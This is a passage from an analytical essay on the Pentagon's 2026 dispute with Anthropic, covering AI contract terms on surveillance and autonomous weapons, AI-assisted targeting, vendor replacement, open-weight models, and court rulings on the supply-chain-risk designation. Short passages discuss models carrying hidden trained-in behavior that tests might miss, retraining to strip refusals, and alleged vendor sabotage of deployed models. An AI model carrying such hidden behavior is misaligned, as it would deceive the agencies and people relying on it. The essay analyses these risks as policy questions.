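The weapons term applies only where some rule "requires human control," a phrase that Directive 3000.09 never uses. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive requires only appropriate human judgment, and that the term therefore forbids nothing at present. OpenAI could answer that the parties had the directive in mind, since they cite it in the next sentence, and that courts try to avoid readings that make a clause pointless. Even if OpenAI won that argument, the contract would add no restriction beyond the Pentagon's existing policy.

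The March term on surveillance is much stronger. It covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information," which agencies believe they may lawfully buy and search. OpenAI therefore got the Pentagon to give up something that the law probably allows, and the term works as a usage restriction much as Anthropic's did. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it probably doesn't cover incidental collection. The term also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws," and a government lawyer could argue that this phrase limits the ban to what the law already prohibits. That argument seems weak to the extent that the term's second sentence refers specifically to bought data.

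OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI's announcement quotes the new contract language but presents this assurance separately. If the assurance is not in the contract, OpenAI would find it harder to enforce.

OpenAI says later changes in the law would not matter, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today." The published wording supports this only in part. The sentence on testing cites the directive by date, but the weapons term refers to whatever law or policy "requires." The intelligence term refers to "applicable" directives, which would normally mean the ones in force when the Pentagon uses the model. The year 1978 in the reference to FISA is part of the act's name, and Congress has amended the act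 many times since. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question in OpenAI's favor.

OpenAI's best defense is its ability to monitor how the Pentagon uses its model, rather than the contract's wording. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It can therefore check whether the Pentagon respects the red lines and end the contract if not. Anthropic had stricter wording but delivered its model to systems it could not monitor. OpenAI claims that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments," and on monitoring, at least, it does seem to be ahead of Anthropic's. OpenAI also argues that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and never planned to use the models for it.

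OpenAI argues that a cloud model cannot power autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need the model on board. That is probably right for a drone that must keep fighting when it loses its connection. The argument is less convincing for a system in which a model in a data center picks targets and sends coordinates to missiles, since the missiles don't need to carry the model.

Critics doubted that the safeguards would hold. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that observers inferred OpenAI had accepted weaker terms, because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won his company's business, but he had also spent months negotiating the same issues with the same officials. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations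 during the week of the amendments raised more questions about how far the company would cooperate with the government.

OpenAI's safety software, if it can block requests, also conflicts with Trump's later memorandum, which directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the agencies depend on. Such software would come closer to giving a company that power than anything Anthropic had on Pentagon systems. If agencies enforce the memorandum strictly, OpenAI could lose the technical control its defense depends on and have only the contract terms in the table.

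### Three hard cases

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys the location records of five million phones in the United States. It has a model find every phone that stopped near a certain foreign consulate and trace each one to a home address. Most people would call this mass surveillance, and Anthropic's limit was presumably meant to cover it. A government lawyer could reply that the agency bought the data legally, that it is looking for foreign agents, and that the Americans in the data are incidental.

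OpenAI's February terms would probably have allowed the search, because it has a foreign intelligence purpose and is not "unconstrained." The March terms may treat the two steps differently. The agency could describe the first scan as a search for foreigners. But when it follows particular phones home, knowing that most of the owners are Americans, it is hard to see that tracking as anything but deliberate.

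A model might analyze drone video and propose targets, with an officer approving each one after looking at the screen for five seconds. Under the directive's definitions, the system is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if the officer actually selects the targets. But the directive also defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target" for engagement, and here the model identifies the targets. Critics could therefore argue that the officer is only confirming the model's selection.

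The directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a share of proposals that an officer should reject. It does require training and displays that let operators make informed decisions, so an inspector could object that five seconds is too short to make one. OpenAI's weapons term would probably not apply, because the model is not directing the weapon "independently." Anthropic's limit may not apply either, since a person has the final say.

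Recent operations have come fairly close to this case. According to court filings from June 2026, the US military used a version of xAI's Grok model inside its Maven targeting system during the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. If five officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The filings do not show how long anyone took, and planners may have listed some of the targets long before.

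During the same war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in US targeting systems. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that if it had, the use would not have violated Anthropic's red lines.

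His answer follows from how the company drew its limits. The company banned lethal autonomous warfare but still allowed Claude to analyze intelligence for officers who then make the decision. Amodei had earlier assured the Pentagon that he did not object to another use of Claude, which one of his executives had reportedly questioned during a military operation. A limit on autonomy does not prevent a human from approving a terrible strike, so the Pentagon would not have needed to redefine anything in the Minab case.

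An "all lawful purposes" term might prohibit more here, at least on paper. If the strike was unlawful, as Amnesty believes, such a license would not have covered using a model to plan it. But, as with any such term, the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether the use was lawful.

### What holds officials to a definition

When Congress defines a term by statute, officials cannot change the definition on their own. FISA defines electronic surveillance this way, and people who intentionally conduct it without legal authority can go to prison. On autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, which covers these weapons.

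The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June draft of the 2027 act, which would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also restrict the use of AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States and require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. But it does not say what human judgment would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. Such a law would prevent Hegseth from deleting the phrase, but he could still interpret it.

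A contract can give a provider some protection against narrow readings. Courts usually give words their ordinary meaning unless the contract defines them or the parties' dealings show that they meant something special. That would help a provider that had banned "surveillance" without mentioning FISA. But if a term remains ambiguous, courts often read it against whoever wrote it, and providers write their own usage policies. A provider is safer if it lists the practices it wants to ban, as OpenAI did with the use of bought data.

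The provider also needs a contract with the government to sue for breach. For Claude Gov, it was Anthropic's partners that agreed to the usage policy, and a subcontractor generally cannot bring a contract claim directly against the government. Anthropic might instead have had to sue or cut off a partner, which was its own customer.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate whether a program follows the law and the department's rules. But a statute lets the secretary of defense stop an investigation that touches on intelligence or operational plans if he considers it necessary for national security, and Congress must then be told. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

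Members of Congress can ask questions, as Senator Gallego did when he gave Hegseth two weeks to answer six, but a single senator cannot force a reply. A committee can issue subpoenas and Congress can cut off funds, but both require votes that the president's party may control. Members who learn about a classified program in a closed briefing usually cannot discuss it in public, so they have trouble building support for such votes.

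Secrecy also hides the definitions. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had been reviewed under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The results of those reviews would be the best evidence of what the department considers an "appropriate" level of judgment.

Courts could settle what a term means, but they rarely get the chance. A person who sues must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 because they often spoke with foreigners whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to, and the information they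 needed to show this was classified.

Plaintiffs who establish standing can still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. An appeals court ended the Wikimedia Foundation's suit against the NSA in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. People harmed by a strike abroad face a different barrier. When the owners of a Sudanese factory sued over the US missile attack that destroyed it in 1998, the D.C. Circuit held that judges may not second-guess a decision to launch such an attack. Courts would probably reject a suit by families from Minab for the same reason.

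A provider that hosts its own model is in a better position than any of these plaintiffs, because it may see the disputed use as it happens. But its cleared employees could not lawfully make a classified program public. If officials insisted on their definition, the company would have to argue in private, ask a court to hear the dispute under secrecy rules, or end the contract.

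## Replacing the provider or working around it

A provider that loses or ends a contract over a usage restriction prevents the restricted use only if the government cannot get the same capability elsewhere. A government can bypass the provider, meaning get that capability without the provider's agreement, by hiring a rival vendor, getting access through a contractor, downloading an open-weight model, or building or adapting its own model.

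### Whose restrictions still apply

| Route | Restrictions that still apply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rival vendor | The rival's | A rival of similar quality that accepts the government's terms |
| Contractor | The original provider's, plus any the contractor adds | A contractor that already has access |
| Open-weight model | Those in the license, if any, and trained refusals until someone retrains the model | Computers and engineers to run it |
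| Model the state builds or adapts | None from outside if the state builds it, or the license's if it adapts one | Money, computing and researchers |

Using a contractor is usually a poor way to avoid a developer's restrictions, because they still apply when the contractor supplies the model, as Anthropic's did when Palantir supplied Claude to the military. A contractor that helped the military violate those restrictions would itself breach the usage policy.

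The Pentagon closed this route itself after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei said the March notice covered Claude only as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. On that reading, a software company may use Claude on a scheduling program for an airline but not on one for the Air Force. It is less clear whether the company could later sell the airline's program to the Air Force. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products and services, and finished code that Claude helped write probably doesn't count as either.

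A state that trains its own model isn't bound by any provider's restrictions, but training one near the frontier would probably cost billions of dollars, many times the ceiling on the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) described the department as developing alternatives to Claude. But Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, spoke of "pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models), which sounds more like bringing in existing models than training a new one.

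### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon mainly replaced Claude with rivals' models, but it had none ready on its classified networks. Anthropic had cleared the security requirements for those networks in late 2024. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on them, according to Scientific American. The military used it mostly to search and summarize intelligence reports, including during the war with Iran.

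In a memorandum in early March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists," according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She called the products an unacceptable risk, but evidently thought some units might have no substitute for them.

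The services moved at different speeds. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, Palantir's targeting system (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But Stanley had said a few days earlier that the Pentagon would need more than a month to start moving its operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

The deadline also slipped. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27, and Davies's 180 days on September 2. On April 2, a week after Judge Lin's injunction, Davies issued a nearly identical order that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. The new order no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, probably because of the injunction.

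Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows how slowly the order reached contractors. The Air Force did not issue its own version, less than a page long, until May 21. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. Some uses could be difficult to find, because a program may rely on Claude through a partner's or subcontractor's software without the program's user knowing.

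On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven had switched "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products," including in Maven. The removal took about seven months. Judge Lin's August ruling did not stop it, because the section 4713 exclusion remained in force.

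The Pentagon does not seem to have published what the change cost, and there is little evidence about disruption. Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. However, he had negotiated against Anthropic and cited no test results.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let users connect a model to their email or other software. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the replacement models are worse than Claude.

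### The replacement vendors

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, but the dispute ended the plan for Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the other two were added on August 31, 2026. The platform is meant to serve more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and 1.3 million had used it by May.

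On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its secret and more highly classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all eight offered a close substitute for Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had leading models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, and NVIDIA mainly makes chips. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released any model by July, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

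When the Pentagon announced that it had cleared eight tech firms to deploy their AI, some of them were still settling the details, and it did not disclose payments or starting dates (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). By early June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

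The Pentagon did not publish the contracts, so it is unclear how many restrictions it avoided by changing vendors. It described the agreements as covering "lawful operational use", but OpenAI, at least, had negotiated red lines of its own. Warren asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. If it had, it would have changed vendors partly to avoid a concession it then made to another company.

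The new agreements also improved the Pentagon's bargaining position. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake because the model's developer might fall behind its competitors, which would be a reason to have several vendors even without a dispute.

### The government's continued use of Mythos

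While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 organizations in April 2026 because it could attack computer systems. The NSA was one of those organizations, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was under orders to remove the company's products.

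On April 17, Amodei discussed government use of Mythos with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. By the end of the month, White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation (Axios, *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, 2026). Critics can cite this as evidence that the security finding was a pretext, but it also shows that officials did not think they could easily replace Mythos.

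They had some reason to think so. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

The NSA also had a hardware problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a New York Times report that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos ran on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks, and Wiles personally approved the arrangement. So even an equally capable rival model could have been unusable for the NSA that year.

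Anthropic agreed to help the NSA put Mythos into use, so the agency was not working around the company. About six Anthropic engineers worked at the NSA on this, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). It is unclear whether the work included offensive operations or which usage restrictions applied.

The civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview in June. It still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By July it was reportedly using the model to look for flaws in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*).

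Parts of the NSA then lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). On July 1, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that users would regain access with the Commerce Department's permission.

The administration was still divided in September, when a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). It is unclear whether the Pentagon's later statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products covers the NSA, or how widely civilian agencies now use Mythos. The agencies' dependence on it may be temporary. Rivals would have matched the April version of Mythos by about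 November if Epoch AI's estimate was right and they kept to the trend. But Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so it may still be ahead.

### Open-weight models

Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot monitor how officials use it or end their access. Many of these models come with standard software licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow use for any purpose. Others come with a usage policy. For example, Meta's policy for its Llama models banned military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

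Such a ban is hard to enforce against a state. Reuters reported that same month that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said the researchers had violated its policy, but it had no practical way to take the model back. A developer would also have trouble stopping the US government. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, generally limits a copyright owner to seeking money from the government, so a court could not rely on copyright to order an agency to stop using the model. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

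Anyone who has the parameters can also retrain the model, so a government with capable engineers could remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

The government does give up some capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and a delivered copy of a closed model also falls behind until the provider replaces it. That delay often matters little for summarizing reports or translating documents, but it can matter much more in cyber defense, where an attacker with a newer model may find a flaw first.

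The best open-weight models are also Chinese, which is a bigger obstacle for the US government. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese models among American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

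The security argument has some merit even though a Chinese developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The developer could have trained hidden behavior into the model before releasing it, and a buyer's tests might miss that behavior. Government lawyers raised the same risk of hidden behavior about Claude.

If the government followed the chairs' advice, its agencies and contractors would have to rely on weaker American open-weight models or wait for better ones. The Pentagon has started to invest in such models. Michael said in May that the agreements for classified networks included open-source providers, which he called "a new effort" for the department.

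### When bypass works

A government can bypass a provider most easily when several vendors have models of nearly equal quality. The Pentagon could replace Claude for general intelligence work because OpenAI, Google and xAI all had strong language models and were willing to sell them. The NSA had fewer alternatives to Mythos.

Portable systems also make it easier to replace a provider. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing military software and appeared only in certain places. Engineers could therefore probably change the model without rebuilding the software beneath it. They still had to get each replacement approved for classified use and make sure it ran on the available chips.

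The way a provider delivers its model also affects how much time the government has to replace it. Anthropic could not shut down the delivered copies of Claude, so the military could keep using them in a war while it prepared the replacements. Stanley estimates that if Anthropic had hosted the model itself and cut off service in February, commanders would have had no comparable model on their classified networks for at least a month.

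Finally, the government needs staff who can test replacement models on the tasks those models will perform. Users may prefer a model because it is faster or writes better, even if it makes more mistakes in identifying targets. Warren asked Hegseth what tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different providers' models on the same task. In May the department had cited the number of users, prompts and agents on GenAI.mil as evidence of progress, but those figures don't measure the models' accuracy.

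## Declaring a provider a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon could have dropped Claude without making any finding against Anthropic. Hegseth instead declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, section 3252 and section 4713. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, noted that the department had used a rarely invoked law instead of ordinary purchasing channels.

Congress wrote both statutes to keep compromised technology out of government systems, and the two share much of their wording. In August 2026 Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, but a month later the D.C. Circuit held that it met the one in section 4713. The definitions differ, but the courts also disagreed about how closely a judge should check the Pentagon's reasons.

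### The two statutes

Each statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will interfere with a product, at almost any stage of its life, and so affect how it works. Both definitions cover a spy adding a hidden chip to a router at the factory so that the router copies messages to a foreign government.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
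| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function, or the information on it |
| Who may use the power | The secretary of defense | The head of any executive agency |
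| What the power protects | National security systems | The agency's information technology more generally |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| First court | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

An "adversary" is an opponent, while "any person" in a federal statute normally includes companies and does not imply hostility. To "subvert" something is to undermine it. "Manipulate" is more ambiguous because it can be neutral (a surgeon manipulates an instrument) or sinister (a trader manipulates a market). Much of the D.C. Circuit case was about which sense Congress meant.

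Congress passed what became section 3252 as part of the defense authorization act for 2011. A Senate report explained that the globalization of the technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers, for instance with counterfeit or malicious code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

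Section 4713, enacted in December 2018, gave every agency head a power much like the one the Pentagon already had. Congress had banned federal use of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky a year earlier, and had restricted purchases from the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in August 2018.

An exclusion under section 3252 or section 4713 requires written findings that national security makes it necessary and that no less intrusive measure would reasonably suffice. Under section 3252, the secretary must also send committees of Congress a discussion of the less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

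Section 3252 does not give the company a hearing before the decision. Judge Lin presumed this was because most of the hostile suppliers Congress had in mind were foreign and had no due-process rights. Under section 4713, the agency must normally notify the company and let it respond before deciding. If national security requires immediate action, the agency can act first and notify the company "as soon as practicable" afterwards, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

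A section 3252 finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, as a contractor or subcontractor, from purchases for national security systems. It does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. For example, a company building a missile-warning network could not put Claude into the network, but its accountants could still use Claude to prepare the company's tax return. Under section 4713, an agency can bar the supplier from its contracts and their subcontracts, even if no national security system is involved. A finding under either statute applies only to the agency that makes it.

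The Pentagon's removal order covered "all DoW systems and networks," including ordinary office systems. (Judge Lin dated the order March 5 and the D.C. Circuit dated it March 6.) Section 3252 alone could hardly support an order that broad, so the order's full scope probably depends on section 4713 or on the Pentagon's ordinary right to choose its own software.

### Debarment and the ban on commercial dealings

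Officials can exclude a company as a supply-chain risk because of what someone might do in the future, so they do not have to prove misconduct, whereas debarment depends on past misconduct. Hegseth's section 3252 designation was narrower than a debarment because it covered only Pentagon work, but it had no end date. Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the department that made the decision.

Hegseth's announcement of February 27 went well beyond both statutes. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails, even though no military system would be involved.

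Government lawyers conceded in the California case that Hegseth had no statutory basis for this ban, and did not defend it. They asked Judge Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote, since he lacked the authority to order it. She instead read the ban as written. Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and at an earlier hearing his lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against it. The Pentagon could also enforce it quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that disobeyed. Several law firms had already warned clients that military contractors might do best to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

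The concession covered only the ban on commercial dealings. The government continued to defend both supply-chain findings.

### The memorandum behind the findings

The Pentagon's reasons come mainly from the four-page memorandum that Emil Michael completed on March 2, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the company might impair Claude when the military needed it, because Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, rejects some lawful uses and had questioned a military operation.

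| Step in the argument | Michael's grounds | Factual objection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shapes the model | It can "alter system guardrails and model weights," and the technology is opaque | It cannot change a delivered copy, the Pentagon tests each new version, and other AI developers shape their models too |
| It rejects some lawful uses | It insisted on limits stricter than the law | It stated the limits openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them without reporting a security concern |
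| It questioned an operation | An executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad | The record shows no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object |
| It might impair the product | A "hostile" company could disable or alter Claude during combat | The record shows no plan or attempt, and Anthropic has no access to deployed models |

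The D.C. Circuit quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that the company trains Claude to follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality." A company that trains a model this way could make the next version less willing to help with surveillance without changing the copies it has already delivered.

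Michael claimed much more than that in his memorandum, warning of hidden backdoors and of "drift" in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a declaration on March 17, he still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. This change makes the original memorandum look poorly researched, though it does not resolve the narrower concern about updates.

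The history of Anthropic's limits also weakens the memorandum. While the limits were in force, a Pentagon security agency granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government also approved Claude for its most demanding category of unclassified cloud work. These reviews are good evidence that officials considered Anthropic trustworthy, but weaker evidence that it would support every lawful mission, which the reviewers did not assess.

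The episode involving the military operation is the hardest to judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that it had voiced concern to Palantir over how the military used its technology on January 3, when US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the questioning "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

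The record in the California case does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael described the use in his memorandum as "clearly permitted" by the contract. An official could reasonably worry that Anthropic might object even to uses it had agreed to. But a supplier may have good reasons to ask how its product performed in an operation, and Amodei had clarified the company's position before Hegseth acted.

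Michael also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," but open disagreement is still weak evidence of a plan for secret sabotage. Anthropic had told the Pentagon which uses it rejected, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another vendor. A company planning to tamper with its model would more likely have signed the contract and kept quiet.

The government's theory of secret tampering also applies whatever the contract says. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." If so, the risk would have remained even if Amodei had accepted every term on February 27. Any rival whose engineers disliked a military program would pose the same risk, whatever it had signed.

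The government has a better argument that does not depend on sabotage. A commander needs to know in advance that a system will do what the mission requires. If the supplier rejects some lawful missions, the commander may have to argue about what a restriction means during an operation, or may find that a newly trained model will not perform a task the old one did. Both could happen even if everyone at Anthropic acted honestly. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that Judge Lin's ruling in California gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that results when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

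Uncertainty about a supplier is a strong reason to buy from someone else. But Congress did not define supply-chain risk as such uncertainty, so the government still had to show that its concern met the statutory definition.

### Judge Lin's reading of section 3252

Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She held that an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system is someone who acts covertly, and that Congress did not have "overt, public positions regarding contract terms" in mind. Michael had written that Anthropic met the definition because its unreasonably restrictive terms gave it an operational veto. Lin found that such terms had no apparent relation to the conduct Congress was trying to prevent.

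She also rejected lost trust as a justification for the designation. Many of the Pentagon's technology vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that were enough, the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute's limits would have no effect.

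The government answered that the Pentagon has special expertise in predicting supply-chain risk. Lin accepted that courts owe the Pentagon deference. But a judge can defer to a prediction only if the agency has given some evidence for it, and Lin found no "articulable basis" for suspecting Anthropic of covert sabotage.

Lin's second main ground was that the record showed Hegseth had not really considered less intrusive measures before finding that none were available. He stated that finding repeatedly, but neither his determination nor Michael's memorandum discussed any such measure, and his six identical notices to congressional committees left out the explanation that the statute requires.

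Instead of declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could have ended its agreement with the company, kept the tested version of Claude until a replacement was ready, or refused to install new versions. Government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a serious point because the military got Claude through other companies, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. Lin also noted that ordinary purchasing rules seem to address risky subcontractors. For example, contractors need a compelling reason to give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000, unless it is for an off-the-shelf commercial product.

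Michael had also assessed the risk himself, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He said reorganizations in 2025 had moved responsibility for AI assessments to his office, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. This mattered because an intelligence official with no part in the talks might have been less inclined to treat a difficult negotiation as a security threat.

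Finally, the timing suggested to Lin that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision Hegseth had already made. He announced the designation on a Friday, Michael completed his memorandum the next Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on Tuesday. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's preliminary report. It was dated February 26, two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation, and contained no evidence of the alleged risks. Lin set the designation aside.

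### The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713

The D.C. Circuit panel appeared divided at oral argument in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach. On September 25 Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the exclusion, and Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

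Anthropic argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to stop hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries was neither. The majority instead started with the statute's wording. It held that "manipulate" can simply mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and that "deny" can mean "to decline to grant or allow," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

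With those meanings, the definition fits Anthropic fairly easily. The company is a legal person, and it controls Claude's design when it trains the model. A model trained to refuse a task declines to provide that function. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but that the definition depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

Anthropic's best factual point was that it has no "kill switch" or other access to a delivered model. That point had badly damaged the government's case in California, but the D.C. Circuit found it irrelevant, because Anthropic shapes each new version before delivery and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The military could keep an old copy of Claude that it had already tested, but rivals and enemies would soon have something better.

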